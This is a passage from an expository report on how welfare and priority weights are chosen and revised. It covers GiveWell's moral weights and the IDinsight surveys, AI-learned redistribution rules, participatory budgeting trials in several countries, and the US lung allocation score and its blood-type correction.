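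This difference can change a decision. In the paper's example, two policies cost the same. Policy A raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 on the scale, and policy B raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. With the median weights of 100 for A's gain and 50 for B's, A scores 100,000 and B scores 75,000. With an α of −0.10, B would score much higher than A. Respondents with more education found the questions clearer, so excluding people who didn't understand them would also give educated people more influence over the weights.

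A different format can shift the weights even more. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study in which 300 British adults chose between a certain level of life satisfaction and a gamble on a higher or lower one. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 based on the dial answers, but only about 2 to 13 based on the gambles, depending on how the answers are combined. Research on income shows a similar gap. People who judge transfers from a richer person to a poorer one usually give an α between 0.1 and 0.5, while people who compare whole societies give one between 1 and more than 3.

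Decision analysts identified two other distortions decades ago. One is that when the range of outcomes changes, people adjust their weights much less than they should, as von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Suppose a council scores its worst plan 0 and its best plan 1 on each objective, and gives health a weight of 0.7 and roads 0.3. If the difference in health between the worst and best plans then halves, moving from 0 to 1 on health is worth half as much as before. The ratio of the weights should fall from 7:3 to 3.5:3, which lowers the weight on health to 0.54. A council that keeps the weight at 0.7 has unintentionally doubled the value it places on each unit of health relative to roads. Swing weighting is meant to reduce this error.

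The other distortion arises when designers influence the weights by splitting an objective into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people gave an objective more total weight when it appeared as several detailed parts. A resident who spreads weight evenly would give health half the total weight if the list contained only health and roads, but two-thirds if it contained physical health, mental health and roads. The city that split its pollution objective in two may have raised the total weight on pollution in the same way.

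People's answers also vary when the question stays the same. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

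Two weeks is a short time for someone's values to change, so much of this variation is probably indecision. A system that learns weights after deployment and updates after every answer may mistake that indecision for a change in values. Designers who ask once and freeze the result risk building the indecision into the weights. Averaging over many people removes much of the random variation but not a bias that everyone shares, such as the one caused by splitting an objective.

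### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell, an American organisation that directs donations to charities, has revised its "moral weights" several times and published its reasons. The weights compare outcomes such as preventing a death and raising a poor family's income, measured in units of the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. According to GiveWell (2025), the weights at first came mainly from its staff, each of whom could propose a set. In early 2019, preventing a child's death counted for 48 units and preventing an adult's for 85. The staff understood how the weights would be used, but they had limited insight into the lives of the people affected, and the weights shifted as employees came and went.

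In the same year, GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents put more value on saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than the staff had. They also valued young children's lives above adults', whereas the staff had done the reverse. IDinsight reported that most respondents gave clear ethical reasons, and that misunderstandings were too rare to discredit the results.

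GiveWell responded by setting both weights at 100. Suppose one programme prevents a child's death and another, at the same cost, doubles the consumption of 60 people for a year. The second programme scores higher under the staff's weights, by 60 to 48, but the first scores higher under the new ones, by 100 to 60.

Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) reports that GiveWell based its new weight of 100 on a staff figure of 47 and a survey estimate of 230. A weighted average of the two equals 100 only if the survey counts for about 29 per cent. Even after asking the people affected, GiveWell had to decide how much their answers should count against its own.

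GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) advised against relying too heavily on a single survey with such methods. In an internal document (GiveWell, 2020), GiveWell wrote that "we don't really trust the results" as a coherent and accurate picture of people's preferences. The questions were hard, and respondents may have given the answers they thought they should. Their answers implied that children aged 7 and 8 were much more valuable than those aged 6 or 9, which GiveWell suspected was due to small samples. Many respondents also gave answers that implied a value of more than $10 million per life. GiveWell accepted that this might be a true preference but said it did not help in allocating resources.

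To distinguish more finely by age, GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors in 2020. It then based 60 per cent of the age weights on the donors' answers, 10 per cent on one staff member's earlier weights, and 30 per cent on the years of life lost at each age, partly as a stand-in for the survey in Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell relied most on the donors' answers because they seemed the most plausible and distinguished newborns from one-year-olds. The average value of preventing a malaria death stayed at 100 units, which preserved the main effect of the 2019 survey. But the age weights now depended mostly on donors, who GiveWell noted were not very diverse and knew little about the lives of the people affected.

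GiveWell now assigns a weight of 134 to preventing the death of a five-year-old, 84 to preventing that of a newborn and 86 to preventing that of a forty-year-old. It calls its approach unsatisfactory and "an incomplete work-in-progress". It says that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, some programmes that raise incomes might pass its funding threshold, and it would expect to fund fewer programmes that save lives.

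These still count as fixed weights, but each revision drew on different people. IDinsight argues that weights based only on staff or expert judgement risk drifting away from the values of the people affected. The 2019 revision supports that argument, because the gap it reduced had lasted until someone asked those people for their weights. GiveWell also wanted to avoid large changes from year to year, which would make it hard for charities to plan. Following each new survey closely would have caused such changes.

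### People who refuse to give a number

GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) describes a further grant of $299,083 to IDinsight, which GiveWell recommended in January 2025, mostly to test better ways of asking people for their weights. The main trials took place in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India, in May and June. Interviewers asked people to explain the task back to them, gave them time to think and warned them about the pitfalls of hypothetical questions. They also tried a scoring scheme designed to reward honest answers, and questions about what other people would choose.

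IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made people's preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of additional cash transfers would persuade them to choose the cash programme over one that saved one more child's life, much as respondents had six years earlier. When the choice was between cash and reducing anaemia in children, a large proportion again refused to name a number. When it was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone did.

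A person who refuses may believe that a child's life comes before any amount of income, in which case no finite weight is high enough, or may reject the comparison itself, in which case there is no weight to find. IDinsight could not tell which explanation was right. A weighted sum cannot represent either position. The usual statistical model of choices cannot give a finite estimate for someone who always chooses the life, because every increase in the weight fits the answers slightly better.

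An analyst who needs a number must therefore decide how to treat the refusals, and that decision can affect the result more than the answers do. Suppose researchers ask eight people how many cash transfers would be worth one child's life. Six answer 40, 60, 80, 100, 200 and 300, and two refuse.

| Treatment of the two refusals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 130 | 90 |
| Count each as 1,000 | 348 | 150 |
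| Count each as 10,000 | 2,598 | 150 |

Leaving out the refusals assumes that those people would have answered like everyone else, which is the opposite of what they said. Assigning them a maximum value makes the mean depend on the maximum chosen. The median is more robust because it depends only on the refusals being higher than the other answers, but it assumes that the two people meant "more than any number" rather than objecting to the question. It also fails when more than half of the respondents refuse, as they did over family planning.

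Burone and Decancq (2026) argue more generally, in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, that when people's preferences leave some options unranked, the data give a range of values instead of a single one, and any method that produces a complete ranking has to fill the gap with a value judgement. One response is to keep the range for as long as possible. If a life-saving programme ranks first at every weight from 90 to 150, the analyst doesn't have to choose between those numbers. But a funder with one budget will eventually face a choice that depends on which weight in the range is used, and someone will then have to decide on behalf of the people who refused.

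Similar refusal rates in 2019 and 2025 suggest that the attitude behind them is stable in the population, though they don't show that any individual would answer the same way twice. A system that kept asking after deployment would probably keep getting refusals. IDinsight recommends keeping the 2019 method for comparing lives with income, and suggests that future studies let people deliberate together before they answer.

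### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

Researchers can also avoid asking for numbers by letting people experience the results of different rules and then vote on the rules. *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) did this with an online investment game. It is one of the few experiments to compare a learned rule with fixed ones. Players started with unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them according to a rule.

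The researchers first recorded how people played and voted under various rules. They trained simulated players to imitate them, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and one of three fixed rules, and voted between the two. The fixed rules were an equal split, a split in proportion to each player's contribution, and a split in proportion to the share of their starting sum that each player contributed. The learned rule won a majority against each of them. It compensated players who had started with less and gave little to those who contributed only a small part of what they had.

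Its success shows that votes can lead to a rule that people prefer to several familiar principles of fairness. The comparison favoured the learned rule in one respect, because the researchers had optimised it for votes and had not adjusted the fixed rules. The learned rule did not keep learning while the final groups played, so its weights were learned before deployment and then fixed. The researchers also chose majority vote as the measure of success, which gives no extra weight to a minority that strongly dislikes the result.

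In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Can Promote Sustainable Human Behaviour in a Common-Pool Resource Problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues extended this research to a harder problem: sharing out a resource that lasts only if the people who receive it give enough back. They trained this system to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. It gave generously when the resource was plentiful, temporarily gave less to players who kept too much, and did better than the fixed rules they compared it with. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred the new version.

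## Field trials of participatory budgeting

The players in Koster and colleagues' games voted on rules that researchers had already finished training. In participatory budgeting, residents discuss and vote on part of a real public budget, usually every year, so a government can keep learning their priorities while it spends. Porto Alegre in Brazil started the practice in 1989. *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 11,000 municipalities have since adopted it.

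### A yearly cycle

*The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) describes the usual pattern in Brazil. City officials divide the city into regions and hold assemblies that any resident can attend. There, officials report on last year's projects, and residents list the investments they want and elect delegates. The delegates then agree on a ranking of priorities for the regions. In large cities, residents also elect councillors, who sit with officials on a participatory council. The mayor's team and the council draw up an investment plan from the ranking and a set of weights, such as the share of the population a project would serve, local poverty and the shortage of the service. The legislature votes on the plan, and the delegates check the work until the next cycle begins. The mayor has no legal duty to carry out the plan.

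This process mixes both approaches. Residents supply new priorities every year, but the council decides how much poverty and need count. Gonçalves argues that these criteria should be open to public debate, because "technical" analysis could otherwise distort what residents voted for.

Participants in Porto Alegre ranked basic sanitation among their top three priorities every year from 1992 to 1999, but in none of the years from 2002 to 2004, when housing came first. The share of residents with municipal sewers rose from 46 to 85 per cent between 1989 and 1996, so a weight on sanitation fixed in 1992 could well have become outdated. But attendance grew over the same period, and the ranking may have changed partly because different people were voting.

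### The Kenyan trial

Touchton and Grillos (2026), in *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, compared three ways of involving residents in Elgeyo-Marakwet, a Kenyan county with about 2,000 villages. They randomly selected 200 villages, assigned 67 to consultation, 67 to voting and 66 to deliberation, and used the remaining 1,800 or so as controls. Interviewers asked about 150 households in each of the 200 villages to rank health projects from a standard list, which included water pipes, latrines, handwashing stations, maternal health clinics and water filters. Each of these villages then received one project worth about $1,000.

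In the consultation villages, the researchers chose the project that ranked highest in the survey and told residents about it. In the voting villages, residents heard about the options and the survey results at a public meeting, then voted by secret ballot with little discussion. In the deliberation villages, facilitators asked people to give reasons, listen to one another and try to agree before a secret ballot. About a year after delivery, each village held a day when residents could help maintain the project.

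| Villages | Infant deaths per 1,000 births, before and after | Residents who called the process fair | Average attendance at the maintenance day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.4 → 13.5 | 44% | 28 |
| Consultation | 14.1 → 11.6 | 68% | 51 |
| Voting | 15.3 → 10.3 | 84% | 74 |
| Deliberation | 14.9 → 9.6 | 91% | 87 |

Touchton and Grillos report that, relative to the controls, infant mortality fell by 22 per cent on average, 29 per cent with deliberation and 27 per cent with voting. These figures roughly equal each group's percentage decline minus the controls' decline of about 6 per cent. The same subtraction gives about 11 per cent for consultation.

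The treated villages differed from the controls in more than participation. They had to choose a health project, while county officials could spend the controls' money on other things. The sums were similar, but the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action arranged delivery in the treated villages within six months, outside normal government procedures. Only the treated villages received the household survey, which included questions about health. Any of these differences could have saved lives without a vote. To separate them from participation, the trial would have needed another group of villages where officials chose a health project and the same organisation delivered it.

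The comparison among the three treated groups has fewer confounders, because all of them had the same survey, list, sum and method of delivery. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the ballot, since the consultation villages held no meeting. Deliberation did slightly better than voting, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether better project choices contributed to the results. Touchton and Grillos first report that the three groups chose broadly similar projects, and infer that taking part made residents more willing to act together on health. But they later say the deliberation villages chose more cost-effective projects, such as latrines and handwashing stations. If the projects were similar, a survey was enough to learn what residents wanted, and the extra benefit of meeting and voting came from involvement rather than from more accurate priorities.

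The differences between the groups are also based on few deaths. Touchton and Grillos estimate that the projects prevented about 30 infant deaths in a year. At the rates in the table, this implies about 45 births per village, and about 35 infant deaths in the consultation villages in the final year, 31 in the voting villages and 29 in the deliberation villages. Counts of this size can easily vary by five or six by chance, so the advantage of voting and deliberation over consultation is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The gap between all treated villages and the controls is harder to attribute to chance, because the treated villages had about 95 deaths, compared with the roughly 125 predicted from the control trend.

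In another Kenyan experiment, one-time payments of $1,000 to poor households, made without a vote, reduced infant deaths by 48 per cent (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*). The voting and deliberation villages achieved more than half that reduction with $1,000 per village, plus about another $1,000 in organising costs. This would be a remarkable return, but it needs confirmation in another trial.

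Touchton and Grillos list further limits. They followed the villages for only a year after delivery, families may not have reported every death, and the quality of the discussions varied. The county was politically stable and had used participatory budgeting at a higher level since 2015, so the results may not carry over to places with weaker governments.

The researchers fixed health as the objective before anyone met, which is the trial's main limit for comparing fixed and learned weights. Residents could choose between latrines and water filters but could not choose a road instead, so the trial did not measure how much they value health relative to other goals. Each village also chose only once, so the trial did not test the benefit of learning the weights again every year.

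### Whether spending follows residents' priorities

Brazilian cities had more freedom to choose between objectives, and Gonçalves followed their spending from 1990 to 2004. Mayors decided whether to adopt participatory budgeting, which made it harder to compare adopters with other places. Adopters were larger, richer, more urban and better educated on average, and about half had mayors from the Workers' Party, which had pioneered the practice. Gonçalves adjusted for the mayor's party and compared adopters with increasingly similar places.

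| Comparison | Increase in the budget share for health and sanitation | Reduction in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | 3.3 percentage points | 2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar income or schooling | 1.9 to 2.0 points | 1 |
| Adopters only, using differences in when they adopted | 1.2 points | 1 |

The estimates shrink as the comparison becomes fairer, and the last two reductions in deaths are only weakly significant. Even the comparison among adopters can't rule out that mayors introduced participatory budgeting when they were ready to spend more on health anyway.

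Other studies of Brazil's large cities differ on whether participatory budgeting improves outcomes. *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014) linked it to higher health spending and lower infant mortality over 20 years. The study used statistical matching, which can account only for measured differences between cities. *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010) covered the 220 largest cities and found slightly more spending on health and education but little evidence of better outcomes.

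The Brazilian spending figures are harder to interpret because municipal accounts usually count street paving as health and sanitation, since paving often accompanies new sewers. Porto Alegre's residents ranked paving first in four of the 13 years from 1992 to 2004, so some of the extra "health and sanitation" spending may have gone on roads. They ranked housing first in five of those years, yet adopting areas reduced the share for housing and urban services by 1.5 points. Gonçalves concludes that spending moved towards what residents wanted, a conclusion that fits the votes for sanitation better than the votes for housing.

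An experiment in rural Russia measured more directly whether officials came to share residents' priorities. *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (Beuermann and Amelina, 2014), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 109 settlements in three regions. Officials in 22 settlements received six training sessions on participatory budgeting. Another 22 settlements received the training and two full-time consultants for a year, and 65 received nothing. A new law already required every settlement to hold public hearings on its budget. The consultants also helped residents record their priorities on report cards, elect delegates, approve a budget and a plan for carrying it out, and meet again to check progress.

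None of the settlements that received only training completed the planning stage, while all 22 that also had consultants did. But most of the benefits appeared only in Penza, a region where settlements had governed themselves for ten years. Beuermann and Amelina asked residents and officials separately how they would spend extra money, then calculated the share of residents' top three priorities that were also among the officials' top three. This share averaged 0.68 in the control settlements, and the consultants raised it by 0.20 in Penza. Spending on the category that contained residents' main concerns (local roads, housing and waste) also rose by about $30 per person, compared with a control average of $17, and residents became more satisfied with services.

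In the other two regions, settlements had only recently become self-governing. Officials' priorities did not move measurably closer to residents', and the increase in spending went to cultural institutions, which residents ranked lower. The contrast suggests that a new administration may be unable to act on what it learns. However, the comparison relies on nine assisted settlements in Penza, the only region with experience of self-government, and Penza may have differed in other ways. The experiment also covered only the first budget cycle.

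A yearly vote can correct drift only if politicians also put enough money behind it and keep holding it. Open Government Partnership's *Participatory Budgeting* contrasts Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte, which allocated tens of millions of dollars a year this way, with Blumenau, where residents could decide only on minor changes to existing schools and clinics. But Porto Alegre ended its programme after a decade of slow decline.

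### What taking part does to people

In most of these studies, the places where people took part also got different projects. *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States* (Grieco, Kamara and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of taking part from the effect of the projects in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly invited half of 3,618 property owners to join WhatsApp groups, where members discussed local problems and voted on a project worth about $1,500 for their ward. The other half lived in the same 30 wards and could use the same projects. Any difference between the halves therefore came from taking part and from a phone call telling the invited owners when the project was finished.

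By the end of the study, participants viewed the city council more favourably on all nine measures of legitimacy, including its responsiveness and its use of funds. After the vote but before construction, however, they considered the council more corrupt than the other owners did. Only after seeing the project did they consider the council less corrupt. A system that learned only from the first survey would have missed this change.

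In Freetown, taking part did not make people more likely to pay property tax on average. Payment rose by 7.4 percentage points among supporters of the mayor's party and fell by 4.0 points among everyone else. The tax was politically contested, and the mayor had used the groups' introductory videos to argue for it. Grieco and colleagues conclude that participants learned where the parties stood and adjusted their own views to match. The result shows that politicians can use the same process to ask people for their priorities and to persuade them. In Russia, by contrast, the consultants' help increased local tax revenue by about $33 per person, with increases in both the experienced region and the new ones.

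Participation can also affect who gives feedback later. In a Chinese megacity, Wu and colleagues paired similar communities and randomly chose one in each pair to deliberate and vote on its local budget. Six months after the start, residents of those communities were 14 per cent more likely to report voting in neighbourhood elections and 33 per cent more likely to report attending or following policy meetings. The study measured civic engagement and did not establish whether the budgets improved.

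### Who turns out and who writes the list

Akallah and Tap (2025) observe that people rarely take part when a government offers participatory budgeting. In Porto Alegre, fewer than 1,000 people took part in each of the first two years. After the city built the first projects, attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992 and later to more than 20,000 a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the population. In smaller Brazilian municipalities, attendance often reached 20 per cent of the population.

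Low turnout gives extra weight to whoever attends. A 2002 survey in Porto Alegre found that participants were poorer than the average resident and more likely to be women, retired, active in associations and sympathetic to the Workers' Party. Nobody had set this imbalance as a welfare weight, though someone who wants public spending to favour the poor may welcome part of it. The councillors, who dealt directly with officials, tended to have more education or income than the average resident, so the imbalance could reverse when the council set its criteria.

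The election rules can also reward organised groups. Gonçalves notes that Brazilian assemblies usually elect representatives in proportion to attendance, to encourage people to come. Suppose an assembly elects one delegate for every ten people present. If 100 residents come on their own and a sports club brings 50 members, the club can win 5 of the 15 delegates even if its members are a tiny fraction of the neighbourhood. Yet Open Government Partnership finds that participatory budgeting works best where organised groups inform and mobilise residents, so excluding these groups would make it much less effective.

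Voting by phone doesn't make participation equal. To keep powerful people from dominating the discussion, the Freetown researchers had politicians reply by video instead of joining the groups. But only property owners could take part, and only 4,860 of the 10,503 owners the researchers contacted had WhatsApp. The trial also excluded owners of properties below the median value, because the city had exempted them from the tax. About 80 per cent of those invited joined a group, and 68 per cent of those who joined voted. Younger, better-educated and more politically interested members were more active. In Kenya, where meetings took place in person and the organisers made special efforts to include marginalised people, Touchton and Grillos still found that local elites dominated some discussions.

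Whoever writes the list of options has influence too. Freetown's participants proposed their own projects, but an engineering firm cut the proposals to five it considered feasible within the budget. A few days before the vote, the mayor and ward councillors explained which services they preferred. Water projects won in 28 of the 30 wards. The vote decided the general purpose of the money in nearly every ward, but engineers often chose the specific project. Because of technical problems, more than half of the 28 wards received a different water project from the one they had chosen, and one received a road improvement instead.

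Residents may also favour projects they can easily check. Gonçalves suggests that the votes for paving and sewers could reflect a bias towards visible works as well as real need. A new road is easier to see than better training for nurses, so a budget adjusted to such votes could neglect less visible services. Raters watching videos of care robots had a similar problem, because they could not see how hard the robots pressed.

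### How the counting rule divides the money

Even if everyone votes, the result depends on how officials count the ballots. In the Kenyan voting villages, the project with the most votes won, and residents heard the survey results beforehand, so they had the information they would need to vote strategically. Suppose the survey shows that 40 per cent of a village wants water pipes most, 35 per cent latrines and 25 per cent filters. If the people who want filters prefer latrines to pipes, they can make latrines win by voting for them. Latrines would then get 60 per cent of the vote, though only 35 per cent of the village wanted them most. Touchton and Grillos do not report comparing the survey rankings with the ballots, which might have revealed such voting.

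When a budget can pay for several projects, the rule also determines how much money goes to each group. Suppose the town has $100,000 to spend and 100 voters, who each tick every project they support. The 60 voters in the north want better roads, and the 40 in the south want a clinic.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road resurfacing | $50,000 | 60, all from the north | $833 |
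| Bridge repair | $50,000 | 55, all from the north | $909 |
| Clinic | $40,000 | 40, all from the south | $1,000 |

If the town funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, it resurfaces the road and repairs the bridge, and the south gets nothing.

The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here $1,000. A project can go ahead only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. They split the cost as evenly as their remaining money allows, and at each step the town funds the project whose highest individual payment is lowest. Resurfacing comes first, at $833 each, which leaves the northern voters with $167 each. The bridge's 55 supporters then have about $9,200 between them, which is not enough to pay for it. The southern voters still have $1,000 each, exactly enough for the clinic.

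With the same ballots, the town spends nothing on health under the first rule and $40,000 out of $90,000 under the second. Someone who inferred the town's priorities from its spending would conclude that it cared only about roads in the first case and almost equally about roads and health in the second. Supporters of the first rule can point out that more people voted for the bridge than for the clinic, and supporters of the second can reply that 40 per cent of the voters should have some say over the money. They disagree about how much each group of voters should count, which the ballots cannot settle.

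Equal shares also leaves $10,000 unspent, so the town needs another rule for leftover money. Suppose the town carries the money over to the next year, and everyone would also like a $10,000 playground. If all the voters tick the playground, they pay $100 each. The northern voters can still afford the resurfacing, but the southern voters have only $36,000 left and lose the clinic. If the southern voters leave the playground off their ballots, the northern voters pay $167 each for it and still have just enough for the resurfacing. The southern voters then get the clinic and a free playground, but their ballots don't show that they wanted the playground.

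## Public formulas and fiscal rules before and after they took effect

Many public programmes publish a formula or a limit and apply it to every case until someone formally revises it, whereas residents who vote on a budget every year give their government new priorities each time. Researchers can use official records to compare results before and after such a rule took effect. Governments rarely introduce these rules at random, so other changes at the same time can distort the comparison.

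One of the best-documented formulas determines the order in which patients in the United States are offered donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for allocating organs, introduced it on 9 March 2023.

### How the lung score got its weights

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, describe the earlier lung allocation rules, which sorted patients into 36 classes by features such as blood type and distance from the donor. Everyone in one class came before anyone in the next. A very ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a healthier patient at 249.

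The new score has a maximum of 100 points. For each attribute, a rating scale gives the patient a rating from 0 to 100 per cent, and the patient gets that percentage of the attribute's weight in points. Urgency has a weight of 25, so a patient rated 75.608 per cent for urgency gets 18.902 points.

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 |
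| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Efficiency (distance and travel from the donor hospital) | 10 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |

OPTN's lung committee used several kinds of evidence to choose these weights. Analysts first did a revealed-preference analysis of the old rules, working out which weights would come closest to reproducing their order of priority. For adult donors, distance accounted for 81 per cent of the total weight, medical priority for 10, blood type for 5 and age for 4. Distance had such a large weight because the old rules sorted patients by distance before considering how ill they were, and nobody had deliberately chosen that figure.

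The committee also invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the attributes two at a time, and 196 people did so. They gave survival before a transplant and survival after it about a quarter of the weight each, being a child 20 per cent and efficiency 10 per cent. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the committee did not always adopt their weights. They gave about 12 per cent to having once donated an organ, but the committee settled on 5 per cent, partly because such patients are extremely rare.

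Finally, the committee tested ten sets of weights in computer simulations. With the set it chose, deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260, and the median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles. A weight of 20 on efficiency kept the distance to 236 miles but led to 20 more deaths. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant reduced waiting-list deaths further, to 231. The committee still weighted the two equally, because equal weights gave the best survival over the time before and after a transplant combined. Two months of public comment followed in 2021, before the proposal went to OPTN's board.

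### A forecast that failed

Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Patients with other blood types can also receive type O lungs, so type O patients have to compete with them for those lungs. The committee gave blood type a weight of 5 to make up for this.

In practice the weight counted for much less than 5, because of the rating scale that Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, describes. If p is the share of donors that a patient's blood type rules out, the rating was

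(100ᵖ − 1)/99

For type O, p is 0.50 and the rating is 9.1 per cent, so type O patients got 0.455 points, the maximum, because no blood type rules out a larger share of donors. Type A patients got 0.0455 points, about 0.41 fewer. Patients get up to 25 points for expected survival after a transplant, spread evenly over five years, so a type A patient could make up the difference with about 30 extra days of expected survival.

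The committee had considered giving type O patients more priority. But simulations in 2021 predicted that their transplant rate would rise under every set of weights under discussion, and the committee worried about disadvantaging other patients.

In July 2023, the committee received results for the first three months. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 in the previous three months to 276, while those for every other blood type had risen. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients had dropped from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent. Type O patients were also more urgently ill than others when they received a transplant, although they had not been when they joined the waiting list.

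Analysts then discovered that the simulation had not screened out donors with incompatible blood types. Simulated type O patients could receive lungs from any donor, so the predicted increase came from transplants that could not happen in practice.

The committee had wanted type O patients to gain, but the weights it chose achieved this only in a faulty simulation. Asking more people for their values would not have revealed the mistake, because the 196 volunteers had judged how important each attribute was, not what effect a rating scale would have. Publishing the simulation results in 2021 did not lead anyone to find the error before the score took effect.

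Counting transplants by blood type would have revealed the shortfall under any method of allocation. The explicit formula mainly helped with the repair, because analysts could see how few points type O patients received and could change the blood type scale without redesigning the rest of the score. The new scale first divides p by its value for type O, to give a number q between 0 and 1, and then sets the rating at

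(25^q − 1)/24

Type O patients now got the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. A type A patient needed about 11 extra months of expected survival, up from 30 days, to match a type O patient's score. The weight on blood type was still 5, so someone who compared only the published weights would have seen no change.

OPTN shortened the usual public comment period to two weeks. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation of Lung*, the committee saw the monitoring report on 13 July, the board approved the new scale on 22 September, and the repair took effect on 27 September, 76 days after the first report.

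### Transplants and deaths by blood type

In *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, Weiss and Hawkins (2024) compared three 163-day periods: before the score took effect, under the first blood type scale, and under the new scale. The table gives rates per 100 patient-years. One patient-year is one patient waiting for a year or two patients waiting for six months each. Deaths include patients who left the list because they had become too ill for a transplant.

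| Blood type | Transplants: before → first scale → new scale | Deaths: before → first scale → new scale |
|---|---|---|
| O | 256 → 218 → 263 | 25.7 → 17.4 → 18.0 |
| A | 324 → 470 → 437 | 20.2 → 15.4 → 17.1 |
| B | 353 → 518 → 479 | 20.1 → 21.5 → 19.2 |
| AB | 440 → 897 → 989 | 18.7 → 29.4 → 49.5 |

The death rates for type AB mean little, because there were fewer than 75 such patients in each period. The new scale returned type O patients to roughly their old transplant rate, but the rates for types A and B stayed about 35 per cent above their own earlier levels. Type O patients therefore remained further behind everyone else than they had been before the score was introduced.

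Their death rate had fallen even while they were receiving fewer transplants, so someone who monitored only deaths would have missed the problem. One possible reason for the fall is that the score moved the most urgent patients of every blood type up the list.

Over the whole first year, deaths fell from 24.3 to 17.3 per 100 patient-years, and the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years. The score does not explain all of this improvement, because the total number of transplants also rose, from 2,741 to 3,047. Hospitals used about the same share of available lungs, so more donors probably explain much of that rise. The simulations correctly predicted fewer deaths and longer journeys, but wrongly predicted a lower overall transplant rate.

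Transplants to type O patients had also begun to recover before the new scale took effect. *Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) reports that these patients received 81 to 85 transplants a month in March and April 2023, 102 to 114 a month from late April to September, and 112 to 124 a month under the new scale. Comparing against the worst months would therefore exaggerate the new scale's benefit. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* reports a rise of 11.6 per cent, which matches the increase over the three months just before the change.

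Doctors may have caused some of the early recovery by asking a review board for extra points, which they can do when they think the score underrates a patient. Requests rose in the weeks before the new scale took effect, reaching 59 in the month to 8 September, then fell to between 23 and 31 a month from October onwards. Doctors can use these requests to correct a bad formula for individual patients or to game a good one, and the number of requests is not enough to tell which they were doing.

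*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared about 2,800 adult patients under each scale, adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and transplant centre. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent (plausible range 13 to 47 per cent) but was still only about half the rate for similar type A patients under the first scale. The estimated share of type O patients who died while waiting fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent.

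Lyden and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the new scale had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have received 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths, but types A and B would have had 4.8 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, so on this estimate the new scale did not save lives overall. The case for it rests on fairness to patients who can use fewer donors, which would have been a matter of judgement even if the simulation had been correct.

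The new scale also had the side effect of narrowing the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients, although nobody changed the points for height. Under the first scale, patients 175 centimetres tall received transplants at a rate 65 per cent higher than patients 160 centimetres tall, compared with 42 per cent higher under the new scale. Changing one part of a weighted sum can alter how much every other part matters. The study could not fully separate these effects from other changes over time, though an analysis of only the first four months under each scale gave similar results.

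### A second revision

Two years later, type O patients still had less access than others. According to a committee summary from OPTN (2025), raising the weight on blood type to as much as 50 per cent narrowed the gap in simulations but did not close it, and hardly changed the number of deaths or the median travel distance. The committee also considered keeping the weight at 5 per cent and adjusting only the scale, but type O patients already received the maximum points, so this could do little more than take points from type A patients.

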